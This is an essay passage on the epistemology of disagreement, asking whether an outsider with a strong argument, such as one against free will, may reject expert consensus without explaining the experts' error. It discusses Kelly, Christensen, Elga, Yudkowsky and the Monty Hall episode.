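# Whether a strong argument alone can justify disagreeing with experts, without an explanation of their error

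## The question and the terms it needs

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what people should believe when they learn that others disagree with them. Most of the literature is about disagreements between two people of roughly equal competence. Philosophers have written less about outsiders to a field who find an argument convincing, learn that most specialists reject its conclusion, and cannot say where the specialists went wrong. They are divided over whether the argument alone can justify these outsiders in continuing to disagree.

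Suppose Nora, a retired engineer reading about free will, comes across a well-known argument. If determinism is true, the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Then whatever Nora does tomorrow follows from the laws and from how things stood long before her birth. She has no control over either, so she has no control over what she does tomorrow, and determinism rules out free will. Nora checks the steps for several weeks and finds no gap.

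Then Nora discovers that most professional philosophers accept compatibilism, the view that people could have free will even in a deterministic world. In a 2009 survey, 59% favoured compatibilism, 14% believed in a kind of free will that determinism would exclude, and 12% thought there was no free will. Frances uses this survey in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* as an example of lopsided opinion. Not everyone who voted was a specialist on free will, but the specialists certainly know Nora's argument, since they teach it to undergraduates. She has no idea why it doesn't persuade them.

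### Two kinds of evidence

The argument is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether determinism rules out free will. The survey is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, because it bears on how well Nora has judged the argument. Signs that she was tired or biased would also be higher-order evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the usual illustration. Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane, correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices her altitude. Thin air at that height impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do such calculations there get them right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Aisha would have had the same reason for doubt if she had concluded that the fuel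 was too low, and a colleague checking the same figures on the ground would have no such reason. Yet it looks reckless for her to fly on as though she had learned nothing.

Expert opinion is a more mixed case than altitude. Whiting points out in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that the same fact can be evidence of both kinds. The philosophers' rejection of Nora's conclusion suggests that she has misjudged the argument. It also suggests that there are considerations she has never met, perhaps a rival account of what it is to control one's actions, and those would bear directly on free will. So an outsider may be wrong even if she made no mistake in the reasoning she did.

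A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose Nora's credence in her conclusion was 0.9 before she saw the survey. The dispute is over what it should be afterwards.

### The restaurant bill

The standard example of disagreement comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them calculate each share in their heads. One becomes highly confident that it is $43, and the other that it is $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is especially tired tonight or has drunk much more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as usual.

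Christensen concludes that the diner who got $43 should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. This means becoming less confident in $43, not settling on $44, which neither calculation supports. Christensen later observed in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that even philosophers who resist drawing any general lesson from the case typically grant that this diner should become much less sure.

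These two diners are epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally competent on the question. An epistemic superior is better informed or more competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists the factors to compare: ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Peers can differ on individual factors as long as they have the same overall chance of getting the answer right. For example, a slow diner who checks her work may be the peer of a quick one who does not.

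In a second version of the dinner, the friend who got $45 is a bookkeeper, and in nine out of ten past disagreements the bookkeeper was right and the other diner wrong. The other diner's calculation is the same as before and feels just as solid, but the record now favours $45 by nine to one, and only something unusual about this evening would justify ignoring it. Nora's situation resembles this second dinner, except that she disagrees with a whole profession and nobody has a simple way to check the answer.

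### Explaining the experts' mistake

Nora lacks an error theory, an explanation of why the experts are mistaken on the disputed claim. (In metaethics, the same term refers to an unrelated view, that moral judgements are systematically false.) Error theories differ a good deal in how much they explain.

"They have not seen this argument" is a thin explanation of the experts' error. It describes how they could be wrong, but almost any dissenter can easily offer it. It is sometimes true, since an argument may be new or may have appeared only in a neighbouring field's journals. The obvious test then is to show the experts the argument and see whether they change their minds. Nora cannot use this explanation, because the specialists saw her argument long before she did.

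A full error theory names a particular cause of error and includes evidence that it is affecting these people on this question. In Christensen's example, a mother is sure that her son is the best violinist in his school, but a friend who has also heard him play many times thinks this unlikely. Parents tend to overrate their children, and the friend can know this without relying on any opinion about how well this boy plays. Nora would need comparable evidence, for example that philosophy departments prefer to hire compatibilists, and some reason to think that the preference has little to do with the merits of compatibilism. Many real explanations fall between the thin and the full. "They are too attached to ordinary ways of talking about responsibility" names a cause, but without evidence it is only a guess about other people's motives.

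Someone who tells Nora that she has to explain why the philosophers are wrong might mean any of four things about her position without an explanation: that she should not believe her conclusion at all, that she may believe it but not with high confidence, that she cannot expect to persuade anyone else, or that she should not act on it.

Nora may have to lower her confidence in her conclusion without having to give up her belief in it. Suppose the survey ought to bring her credence down from 0.9 to 0.6. She can still believe her conclusion, in the everyday sense of thinking it more likely than not, though she can no longer be sure of it. If her credence ought to drop to 0.2, she has to give up the belief as well.

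Whether Nora can persuade other people depends on the evidence they have. A friend who has never worked through the argument has only her word against the profession's, and an explanation of the profession's mistake would give that friend a reason to listen. Nora might have no such explanation, convince nobody, and still be reasonable in what she believes. She could also do some good by arguing her case in public even if her own confidence ought to be low. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes a line of thought going back to John Stuart Mill, on which a society gets closer to the truth when some people challenge received opinion. He also notes that it is debatable whether this benefit makes it rational for any one person to refuse to defer.

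The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues are split between surgery and continued medication for one of her patients. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she still has to decide, because every day she spends thinking is a day without surgery. What she should do depends on how likely each option is to work and on the stakes, meaning how bad it would be to choose wrongly. A credence of 0.2 that it will rain is enough to justify carrying an umbrella, but a credence of 0.8 that a mushroom is edible is not nearly enough to justify eating it. An unexplained disagreement with experts might therefore leave someone with too little confidence to believe a warning but enough to take a minor precaution against the danger.

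The philosophical dispute is mainly about belief and confidence. Christensen sorts the positions into steadfast and conciliatory ones. On the steadfast view, Nora may keep her belief if the first-order evidence supports it well, even if she knows that competent people disagree. She does not need an error theory, because a good argument should be enough without one.

According to conciliationism, Nora must lower her confidence when she learns of the disagreement, even if her reasoning was correct. Her inability to explain why so many competent people would be wrong is some evidence that she is the one who is mistaken.

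### Why experts are a different case from peers

Philosophers' conclusions about peers can't simply be applied to experts, because arguments about peers begin from a tie. Christensen compares the diners to two people with year-old watches of the same make, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. I have no reason to trust one of the watches more just because it is mine. Defenders of steadfastness look for something that breaks the tie, such as an insight that one cannot put into words, or the basic trust that all people have to place in their own faculties. When an outsider disagrees with an expert, there is no tie, because we presume before looking at the details that the outsider has made the mistake.

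A small calculation shows how the presumption arises. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, an outsider has an 80% chance, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The outsider alone is wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and the expert alone is wrong 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, then, the expert is right in 18 cases out of 26, or about 69%. If both were right 80% of the time, the figure would be 50%. The expert's disagreement therefore lowers the outsider's chance of being right from 80% to 31%, even though the expert is only somewhat more reliable.

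Those numbers come from track records alone and leave out the strength of the particular argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why that matters with the case of someone who thinks that an acquaintance, Taylor, is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. But he is so sure it is happening that, if Taylor denied it, he would be 95% confident that Taylor was the one mistaken. Steadfast writers who want to defend Nora need her argument to justify similar confidence that she is right and people who are better judges are wrong. Their opponents will say that she isn't justified in being so sure.

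Some of the defences philosophers offer for standing firm against a peer work poorly against an expert. If trust in one's own faculties justified ignoring an equal, it would seem to justify ignoring a superior too, yet most philosophers think a novice should move at least some way towards the expert's view. Richard Foley, a prominent defender of self-trust whom Christensen quotes, makes an exception for people one has special reason to think are in a better position to judge. Christensen thinks one should clearly change one's belief if a friend has more evidence or handles it better. The principle he calls Independence forbids people from using the disputed reasoning to discount their critics, partly because he worries that a non-expert could otherwise dismiss large numbers of experts.

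Someone who disagrees with a superior can also defer completely, which makes little sense between equals. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes treating an adviser as a "guru" from treating one as a peer. Treating an adviser as a guru means, roughly, believing what one expects the adviser would believe if given one's own extra evidence. A peer's conclusion gets the same weight as one's own. The main argument for complete deference is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes a version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone makes up her own mind, then gives the authority's view some extra weight, and sometimes still overrules it. She errs as often as the authority does in the cases where she ends up agreeing with it, and more often in the cases where she overrules it, so she would do better to stop overruling it.

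Lackey thinks this goes too far. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On this view, she would have to set aside everything she knows to the contrary. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers. Worsnip thinks the objection is stronger against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a near-consensus, because it is hard to imagine the overwhelming majority of genuine experts asserting something obviously absurd, and true scientific claims can be very counter-intuitive. The 59% in Nora's survey is a majority but far from a near-consensus.

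The outsider's case also differs from the diners' in a way that slightly helps the outsider. Two diners can check their past answers with a calculator. To check an expert's record, an outsider needs some independent way of knowing the right answers, and anyone who has that has less need of the expert. Worsnip describes the resulting dilemma. If "expert" means someone with public standing as an authority, experts are easy to find but may not be reliable. If it means someone who is reliably right, they deserve trust but are hard to identify. The presumption against the outsider is only as strong as the grounds for thinking that these specialists get this kind of question right. Those grounds are excellent for a bookkeeper's sums, but free will has no agreed answers to check against, so Nora could fairly ask how anyone knows that philosophers are right about it more often than engineers. Her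 question weakens the presumption against her but doesn't remove it, because philosophers have still read far more about free will than she has and spent years on the objections.

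## The steadfast view that a strong argument is enough

The basic idea of the steadfast view is that whether Nora's argument is good doesn't depend on how much philosophers have read about free will. If determinism rules out free will and her reasoning shows why, then she has an excellent reason for her conclusion, and she still has it after reading the survey.

Justin (2025) writes in *More hope for conciliationism* that the view has received largely negative attention since philosophers first proposed it. But many of the arguments against it are about disagreement between peers, and Nora needs arguments that still work when the other side knows more than she does.

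### Kelly's early view

Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence on a question, a peer's disagreement "does not itself tend to undermine the rationality" of her belief.

The objection to Kelly's view is that peers are equally clever and equally well informed, so neither seems to have any reason to favour her own answer. Kelly replies that one may still have judged the evidence better this time. Equally skilled chess players don't always draw, and the winner of one game needn't think herself the better player. Similarly, someone who stands firm against a peer only has to think that she did better on this occasion. For Kelly, whether she is reasonable to stand firm typically depends on whether she actually did better. She may keep her belief if the evidence supports it, but otherwise it was already unreasonable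 before anyone disagreed with her.

Kelly also asks why actual disagreement should matter more than disagreement that might easily have happened. His example is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and an open box contains a thousand. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box. "One-boxers" take only the closed box and "two-boxers" take both. Suppose that philosophers are evenly split. If a tyrant killed all the one-boxers, the resulting agreement would be no evidence for two-boxing. Now imagine a world with the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to find one-boxing more convincing. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here who has read the same arguments. Nora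 could say the same about her survey, since her argument would be no better if the vote had gone the other way.

Kelly's example, though, makes the substantial assumption that the agreement has no deep explanation. When careful people in the real world agree without a tyrant's intervention, one common explanation is that the arguments on their side are better, and their agreement looks like evidence because of that possibility.

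Kelly's other main argument is that counting a peer's opinion may mean counting the same evidence twice. A compatibilist who lists her reasons for compatibilism will list arguments, and won't add her own belief in it as a further reason. If Nora has weighed all those arguments and then also counts the compatibilist's belief, she seems to be giving the arguments extra weight that even the compatibilist doesn't give them. Kelly compares this to an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they drive recklessly on average. If the company could see how recklessly one particular teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from his age. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive, and the comparison is weakest where Nora needs it, because the company sees the driving itself, while Nora may misjudge how good the arguments are even though she can see them. Other people's verdicts could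 help her find out whether she has misjudged them.

The main objection to this view is that someone with a bad argument would also claim to have done better on this occasion. Kelly accepts this, but holds that only the person who judged the evidence correctly is reasonable in making the claim, and it is often hard to tell who that is. He applied this to his own theory of disagreement. Many people he regarded as peers rejected the theory, which he found unsettling, but he did not count their rejection as a reason to doubt it. An opponent will find this frustrating, because Kelly describes what makes people reasonable without giving them any way to check whether they fit the description.

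A further difficulty for Nora is that Kelly limited his claim to peers. He thought any plausible view would give considerable weight to people who have more evidence, have studied it more carefully or are less biased, at least where the dissenter has no compensating advantage. He explained that the experts' belief serves as a stand-in for evidence a person lacks, so part of Nora's reason to defer disappears as she learns what they know. But she could read everything the philosophers have read and still have less practice than they do at judging it.

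### The Total Evidence View

Five years later, Kelly (2010) took back part of this in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He still rejected the equal weight view, a strict form of conciliationism on which people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Suppose two peers with the same evidence have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in some hypothesis, and the evidence makes 0.2 reasonable. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it.

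His best-known objection, which he credits to Aaron Bronfman, is about averaging. Two peers study a complicated body of evidence that makes 0.3 the only reasonable credence. Both misread it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then meet and settle on the average, 0.8. According to the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, and it would be unreasonable to be any less confident, even though all that has changed is that each has met someone else who misread the evidence.

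Kelly thinks the problem arises even for someone who has just formed a credence of 0.7 and doesn't know anyone else's opinion. If opinions alone determine what is reasonable for her to believe when she knows two of them, it is hard to see why her own wouldn't when it is the only one she knows. But then 0.7 would be the reasonable credence for her simply because she had arrived at it.

A defender could answer that being reasonable requires both splitting the difference and having judged the original evidence correctly. Kelly replies with the first pair, who began at 0.8 and 0.2. After they meet, both have the same total evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet on this proposal only one of them is reasonable, which also seems wrong. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that something close to equal weight must be correct.

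The averaging objection is strong against the view that only averaged opinions matter, but much weaker against the milder claim that disagreement should make people less confident. Someone can accept that claim without thinking that averaging makes a credence reasonable. The objection also weakens as more people agree. Kelly grants that if a large number of generally reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would typically become reasonable for them to believe the conclusion once they learned that they had all reached it. The objection therefore supports an outsider who disagrees with a whole profession less than it supports one diner who disagrees with another.

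Kelly's example of a mathematician shows most clearly what he gave up. Working alone, she proves a conjecture that has long interested her field, and she correctly recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to a respected colleague, who examines it with great care and declares it unsound. She then consults others, making sure that they don't influence one another, until the whole mathematical community has rejected the proof. Kelly says it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain that it is sound. He adds that even the first colleague's verdict must count for something. Otherwise, she could approach the second colleague exactly as confident as before, ignore that verdict too, and go on like this through the entire profession.

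She should lose confidence even though she is right, because she can't be certain that she is the one who has judged the proof correctly. Kelly compares her to someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk. Even if he happens to weigh everything perfectly, he should trust the result less than if he had been sober.

In 2005 Kelly doubted that a peer's opinion was evidence about the disputed question itself for someone who already had all the peer's evidence. In 2010 he retreated from that position and said that a peer's opinion typically does bear on what one should believe. His new position, the Total Evidence View, was that what is reasonable to believe depends on the first-order and higher-order evidence together. On this view, when a peer who judged strong evidence correctly meets one who didn't, the reasonable credence for both will usually lie between 0.5 and what the evidence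 originally supported. As more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence, until the original evidence hardly matters.

So on the later view, Nora can't ignore the philosophers, but she can ask how independently they reached their opinions. Kelly quotes G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Someone who believes a thing because his teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own belief, so a few people who reach a conclusion separately may be better evidence than millions who picked it up from one another. If compatibilists mostly learned their view from other compatibilists, the survey is weaker evidence than it looks, and Nora can give the 59% less weight.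 She still wouldn't have an error theory, since people can pick up true beliefs from their teachers as easily as false ones.

In cases at the other extreme, the first-order evidence is so strong that a peer's opinion hardly counts. In the restaurant example, the friend might answer that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole table's bill. Christensen and Elga, who both favour conciliation in the ordinary case, agree that the other diner may more or less dismiss this answer. Kelly thinks his view explains why straightforwardly, because given the size of the bill, $450 can't be right, whoever says so. The diner doesn't have to find out whether her friend misplaced a decimal point or misread the menu.

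One objection to Kelly's later view is that someone with a bad argument can feel just as sure as someone with a good one. Kelly considers a version of this objection in which two equally reliable thermometers give different readings, much like Christensen's two watches. He answers that people who have exchanged arguments are in a better position than the thermometers' owners, because they can examine how each of them reached their conclusion. The critic then questions whether this helps if neither person can tell good reasoning from bad.

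Kelly replies that the critic assumes, without argument, that the two people are equally justified in thinking they judged the evidence correctly. Someone who recognises that the evidence supports her belief has a justification for thinking so. The person who misjudged the evidence cannot have recognised that it supports his belief, because it doesn't. The two may feel equally certain, but Kelly sees no reason to think that beliefs which feel the same are equally justified.

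That seems right, since a mathematician with a sound proof has something that a crank with a bad one lacks. But Kelly has also said that people can't see with complete clarity whether they judged well, and that this is why disagreement should lower their confidence. The less clearly Nora can see whether she judged well, the less she can rely on having recognised that her argument is sound, and philosophers who know the argument well will say they recognise a flaw in it.

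### Geoff and the sleeping pills

Nora might also use these people's response to her argument to decide whether they really are better judges than she is. Elga thought this sort of reasoning absurd. If someone were 70% confident that his friend was the mistaken one every time they disagreed, then after enough disagreements he would become convinced that he was the better judge, without checking a single answer. Kelly agrees that such a policy would be absurd, but he thinks people can sometimes learn from a disagreement that they overrated someone. A member of a seminar may seem sensible in the first week, then spend the rest of the term relying on flimsy arguments and answering objections badly. If the arguments really are flimsy, the others can reasonably stop regarding him as a peer.

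*How modest should you be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the same idea against strong forms of epistemic modesty, such as the one that Lewis (2017) defends in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Its target is a rule it calls the Object-level Reasons Restriction. ("Object-level" reasons are first-order reasons.) Under this rule, people may not use their own impression of the arguments about a claim to decide how far to trust others on that claim. They have to choose their experts first and then accept what those experts conclude. The argument against the rule goes like this:

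1. In choosing whom to trust about sleeping pills, it is legitimate to consider how people reason about medicine in general. Defenders of modesty accept this, and they would leave out a known homeopath.
2. Geoff and Hilda seem equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. Then Geoff starts giving homeopathic arguments about sleeping pills.
3. If homeopathic reasoning about other medicines would count against Geoff, there is no good reason why homeopathic reasoning about sleeping pills should not.
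4. So it is legitimate to trust Geoff less than Hilda on this question because of his arguments on this very question, and the Restriction is false.

The third premise is hard to deny. It would be odd if Geoff could keep his standing just because his worst reasoning was about the topic under discussion.

One objection is that anyone who demotes Geoff is favouring her own opinion because it is hers. In response, the post distinguishes two reasons she might have. "I believe that his reasoning is bad" is a fact about her, while "his reasoning is bad" is a fact about Geoff, which she happens to believe. To find out which reason she is using, she can imagine mistakenly believing that Geoff's reasoning is bad. Surely she should not demote him in that case, so her reason for demoting him is not simply that she believes his reasoning is bad.

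The post credits this distinction to David Enoch's *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010). A truthometer would be a device with a certain probability of giving the right answer, and Enoch argues that people cannot and should not think of themselves only in that way. Someone judging a friend's reliability has to rely on her own view of which of the friend's past answers were correct. When the friend says something that seems plainly false to her, that is one more answer to take into account, and she can only assess it from her own point of view. Enoch concludes that there is very little positive theory to give about peer disagreement in general.

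Geoff can use the distinction too, and he passes the test as easily as his critic does. He can say that her reasoning is bad, that this is a fact about her, and that he would not demote her if he were wrong about it. A steadfast writer will answer that Geoff's reason is false and hers is true, since homeopathy is unscientific. The distinction therefore shows that she isn't being vain, but it doesn't show how likely she is to be wrong about Geoff's reasoning, and her confidence should reflect that likelihood.

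The post considers a related worry, that people would do better to follow a strict rule against demoting anyone in this way. A mercantilist, who thinks a country gets rich by exporting more than it imports, could use the same freedom to dismiss every trade economist. The post replies that his problem is bad reasoning, and that the Restriction wouldn't fix it, because he could still use his views on trade to dismiss economists on every other subject. It adds that people have to do this kind of assessment well, as the charity evaluator GiveWell and the economist David Roodman do when they filter research by the quality of its methods after a great deal of work.

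I think the argument succeeds against an absolute ban, but it supports Nora less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, anyone who dismisses Geoff is siding with nearly the whole medical profession against one eccentric. Second, they can explain his error, because they know he is relying on homeopathy. Nora has no such explanation for the philosophers' disagreement. She knows only that they reject a conclusion that seems to her to follow.

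### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, attacked epistemic modesty in a 2017 book about when people can trust their own judgement over that of experts and institutions. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post inspired by the book, appeared within days of Lewis's essay and made very similar points.

Yudkowsky still thinks people should take each other's judgment into account. If he were designing a brain that he expected to have some flaws, he would have it spend most of its time thinking about the world, and less of it estimating how reliable it and other people were. It would raise its estimate of anyone who turned out to be right more often than it had predicted. He describes disagreeing with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to disregard sunk costs, meaning time or money already spent that can't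 be recovered. He wanted to write a careful script for the lesson, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise a session. The script took two months and was, by his standards, a miserable failure. Afterwards he became reluctant to disagree with Salamon, especially when she had heard his reasons and still thought he was wrong.

Yudkowsky objects to deferring to people in general, without this kind of evidence about them. Defenders of modesty often ask what someone would say to a crackpot who also claims to have unusually good judgement. He thinks this question depends on a bad rule, under which a person must put herself in a very broad group, such as people who think their own methods are better than average, and assume that she is wrong as often as the group is. She may not use anything more specific that she knows about herself.

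He applies the rule to dreams. People who are dreaming often believe that they are awake. On his figures, someone who considered only that she belonged to the group of people who think they are awake would have to conclude that there was about a 33% chance that she was asleep. This is absurd, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that a waking person has much more evidence to go on. Dreamers don't know that they are dreaming, but "when you are awake, you know you are awake." The waking person shouldn't throw that evidence away just because a dreamer can't use it properly.

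Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone is consistently modest. When he pointed out to a defender of modesty that most people in the world believe in God, the man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that someone who rejects the majority view this way is using his own judgement to decide when other people's opinions count, and so needs a reason to deny others the same freedom.

Yudkowsky accepts that a crackpot could misuse this advice. He quotes a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it difficult to write bad code. He thinks it is just as hopeless to look for rules of reasoning that a crackpot couldn't abuse, and that the attempt would make everyone else reason worse.

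He is right that the crackpot's existence doesn't refute a good argument. But the dream example works because waking people have very good evidence that they are awake. Aisha, by contrast, is calculating her fuel at a height where pilots feel clear-headed whether or not thin air has impaired them. Even if she is unimpaired and her calculation is perfect, it would be reckless for her to say that impaired pilots don't know they are impaired but clear-headed pilots know they are clear-headed. She has nothing to distinguish her situation from that of the pilots who get it wrong. The dream example can't settle whether Nora is more like the waking person or more like Aisha, because that depends on how well people can tell a sound philosophical argument from an unsound one.

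Yudkowsky adds that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else, which he hasn't. Raz's argument about authority implies that modest people would do better, at least where the authority is more reliable and people can identify it.

He is also not a pure example of someone who thinks a strong argument is enough. Other chapters of the same book explain how experts and institutions fail, for instance when decision-makers gain nothing from deciding well. A reader who used the whole book would often have both an argument that the experts were wrong and an explanation of their error.

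### The burden of explaining other people's mistakes

The remaining argument is simpler, and Nora can use it whatever she thinks of Kelly, Enoch or Yudkowsky. Whether determinism rules out free will is a separate question from why most philosophers think it doesn't. Answering the second question would take psychology, sociology and perhaps some history of how departments hire, and Nora could know a lot about the first without knowing any of this. If she had to answer both before she could believe anything, she would face an extra burden unrelated to the quality of her argument.

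Having to explain the experts' error could also make Nora's thinking worse. Explanations of why large groups hold their opinions are usually less certain than a good proof, so her belief could never be more secure than an amateur's guess about strangers' motives. She would also be under pressure to make such a guess. "They're all afraid of what would happen to morality" is easy to come up with and hard to check, and saying it would teach her nothing about free will. Critics such as Frances object when people in her position keep their belief without an explanation, but they presumably don't want her to invent one.

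The favourite example of someone who was right without an explanation of the experts' error is Marilyn vos Savant. In September 1990, in her column in the American magazine *Parade*, she answered what is now called the Monty Hall problem, named after a television game show host. A contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times out of three.

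She received about 10,000 letters, close to 1,000 of them from people with doctorates, and most of the writers told her that she was wrong. She wasn't. The contestant's first choice is right one time in three, and in those cases switching loses. In the other two cases out of three, the car is behind one of the doors the contestant didn't choose. The host has to open the one with the goat, so the remaining door has the car and switching wins. (This assumes that the host always reveals a goat and always offers the switch. The published question didn't spell out every rule, but most of the critics seem to have understood the game as she did.)

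Vos Savant didn't need to know why so many educated people had got the puzzle wrong. A person who can list three equally likely cases and count the wins has something close to a proof. Psychologists have since published a good deal on why the puzzle is so hard, but it would be strange to say that she had to wait for their results before trusting her answer. Her case is like the $450 dinner, except that thousands of people insisted on the wrong answer.

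The letter-writers also had a short argument. They said that two doors remained and the car was equally likely to be behind either, so switching made no difference. They trusted their own reasoning, and many were scornful of hers. This is a problem for anyone who concludes from the episode that people should trust a simple argument that seems conclusive, because thousands of people did that and were wrong. Like Kelly, a defender of the steadfast view would reply that her argument was good and theirs was bad, and that she would have been wrong to treat the two alike because both sides felt sure.

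Vos Savant had some advantages that Nora lacks. Her critics' view wasn't the considered consensus of specialists. Many had probably given the puzzle only a few minutes, and it is close to a trick question, so it is easy to get wrong. The statistician Steve Selvin had also published the correct answer in 1975. Her claim was easy to test, too. She asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game, and the results supported her answer. Anyone can run the same test with three cups and a coin, without relying on the disputed reasoning.

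The burden argument establishes that Nora's argument isn't flawed just because she doesn't know why philosophers reject its conclusion. But it doesn't show that she should stay as confident once she learns that they reject it. Kelly's mathematician has no idea why her colleagues reject her proof, and Kelly still thinks she should be less sure of it. How much confidence she can keep depends on how strong the proof is and how clearly she can see that it works. Nora's argument is about as short as vos Savant's, but it depends on one step, from having no control over the past and the laws of nature to having no control over what follows from them. Compatibilists have disputed that step for decades, and unlike vos Savant's answer, it can't be checked by playing a game a few hundred times.

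## The conciliationist view that unexplained disagreement signals one's own mistake

Compatibilists reject a step in Nora's argument that seems sound to her, so either she or they have made a mistake. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked of such conflicts, in *The Methods of Ethics*, that if I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, comparing our judgements leaves me neutral, at least for now.

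Conciliationists hold that Nora can't use her argument as evidence that the philosophers are the ones who have probably gone wrong, because the two sides are disputing whether the argument shows anything. Once she puts it aside, she has more reason to suspect her own mind than theirs, so she should lean their way.

### The Independence principle

This reply relies on Christensen's Independence principle. Under this principle, people should not rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief about a claim when they evaluate the epistemic credentials of someone else's stated belief about it to decide how or whether to change their own. The rule covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so Nora can't get around it by citing her premises instead of simply saying that the philosophers are wrong.

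Applied to Nora, the argument for losing confidence goes like this:

1. Nora and most specialists disagree, so one side is mistaken.
2. In working out which side that is likely to be, she has to set aside her argument about determinism.
3. She still knows a good deal about the two sides. The specialists have spent years on the question and its objections, and she has spent several weeks.
4. This makes it more likely that the mistake is hers.
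5. So she should become less confident, even if her argument is in fact sound.

An explanation of the experts' error would make a difference at the third step. If Nora found good evidence of biased hiring in philosophy departments, she would have a reason, independent of her argument, to trust philosophers less on this question, and she could regain some confidence. But if she says that they must have overlooked something because her argument is so clearly valid, she is relying on the argument again.

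The explanation doesn't have to be very specific. In another of Christensen's restaurant cases, a diner works out her share with pencil and paper, checks it, and repeats the sum several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Many people feel the diner can stay nearly as confident as before, and critics of Independence think this is because she can justifiably dismiss her friend's answer on the basis of her own arithmetic.

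Christensen explains it differently. Two people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so the cause must be something unusual. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk, or only pretending to check. The diner can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for her friend. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so she isn't relying on her calculation. But when two people do the sum once in their heads, a disagreement is probably due to an ordinary slip, which neither can rule out for herself. Nora's disagreement is like this second case, because people often misjudge philosophical arguments without noticing, and she can't plausibly suppose that most of the profession is joking or lying.

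Christensen also answers Kelly's seminar example, in which the other members gradually stop regarding someone as a peer. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the rest come from a careless publisher and are right only 1% of the time. Someone who knows that her almanac is a good one compares it with a stranger's. If they disagree on a single yes-or-no question, hers has only about a 60% chance of being right. If they disagree on 17 questions out of 17, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and she can trust hers again on all 17. In the same way, a person can lose confidence after one disagreement and regain it after many, if she had good reason at the start to think she wasn't the unreliable one. This is little help to an outsider who disagrees with hundreds of specialists who mostly agree with each other, because the simplest explanation is that the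 outsider is unreliable.

Christensen argues that the original evidence still matters under Independence. Kelly had objected that when two peers start with confidence of 0.8 and 0.2 and meet at 0.5, it would be strange if only one of them were reasonable. Christensen thinks only the one who read the evidence correctly is reasonable, and he doesn't find this strange. He imagines a drug trial in which there is a 50% chance that he has taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. This gives him a strong reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but gives nobody else a reason to doubt theirs, so the same fact can matter differently to different people. A peer's opinion is likewise a check on a person's reasoning in a way that the person's own opinion can't be. For the person who correctly arrived at 0.2, the peer's 0.8 is a reason to move up to 0.5. For the person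 at 0.8, the original evidence and the peer's opinion both favour 0.2, so he is still too confident at 0.5.

If this is right, Nora can have reasoned perfectly and still be unreasonable if she stays at 0.9.

### How often dissenters can explain the majority's mistake

Frances argues that even professionals can seldom solve a problem like Nora's by finding an error theory. He begins with a dietician who concludes, after an investigation her colleagues would consider thorough, that the chocolate in most candy bars causes schizophrenia. A survey then shows that 18% of dieticians agree with her, 71% disagree, and the rest take neither side. Frances thinks she would be unreasonable to keep her belief without some excuse, such as knowing that the others lack a key piece of evidence or that a virus has killed most of the dieticians who agreed with her.

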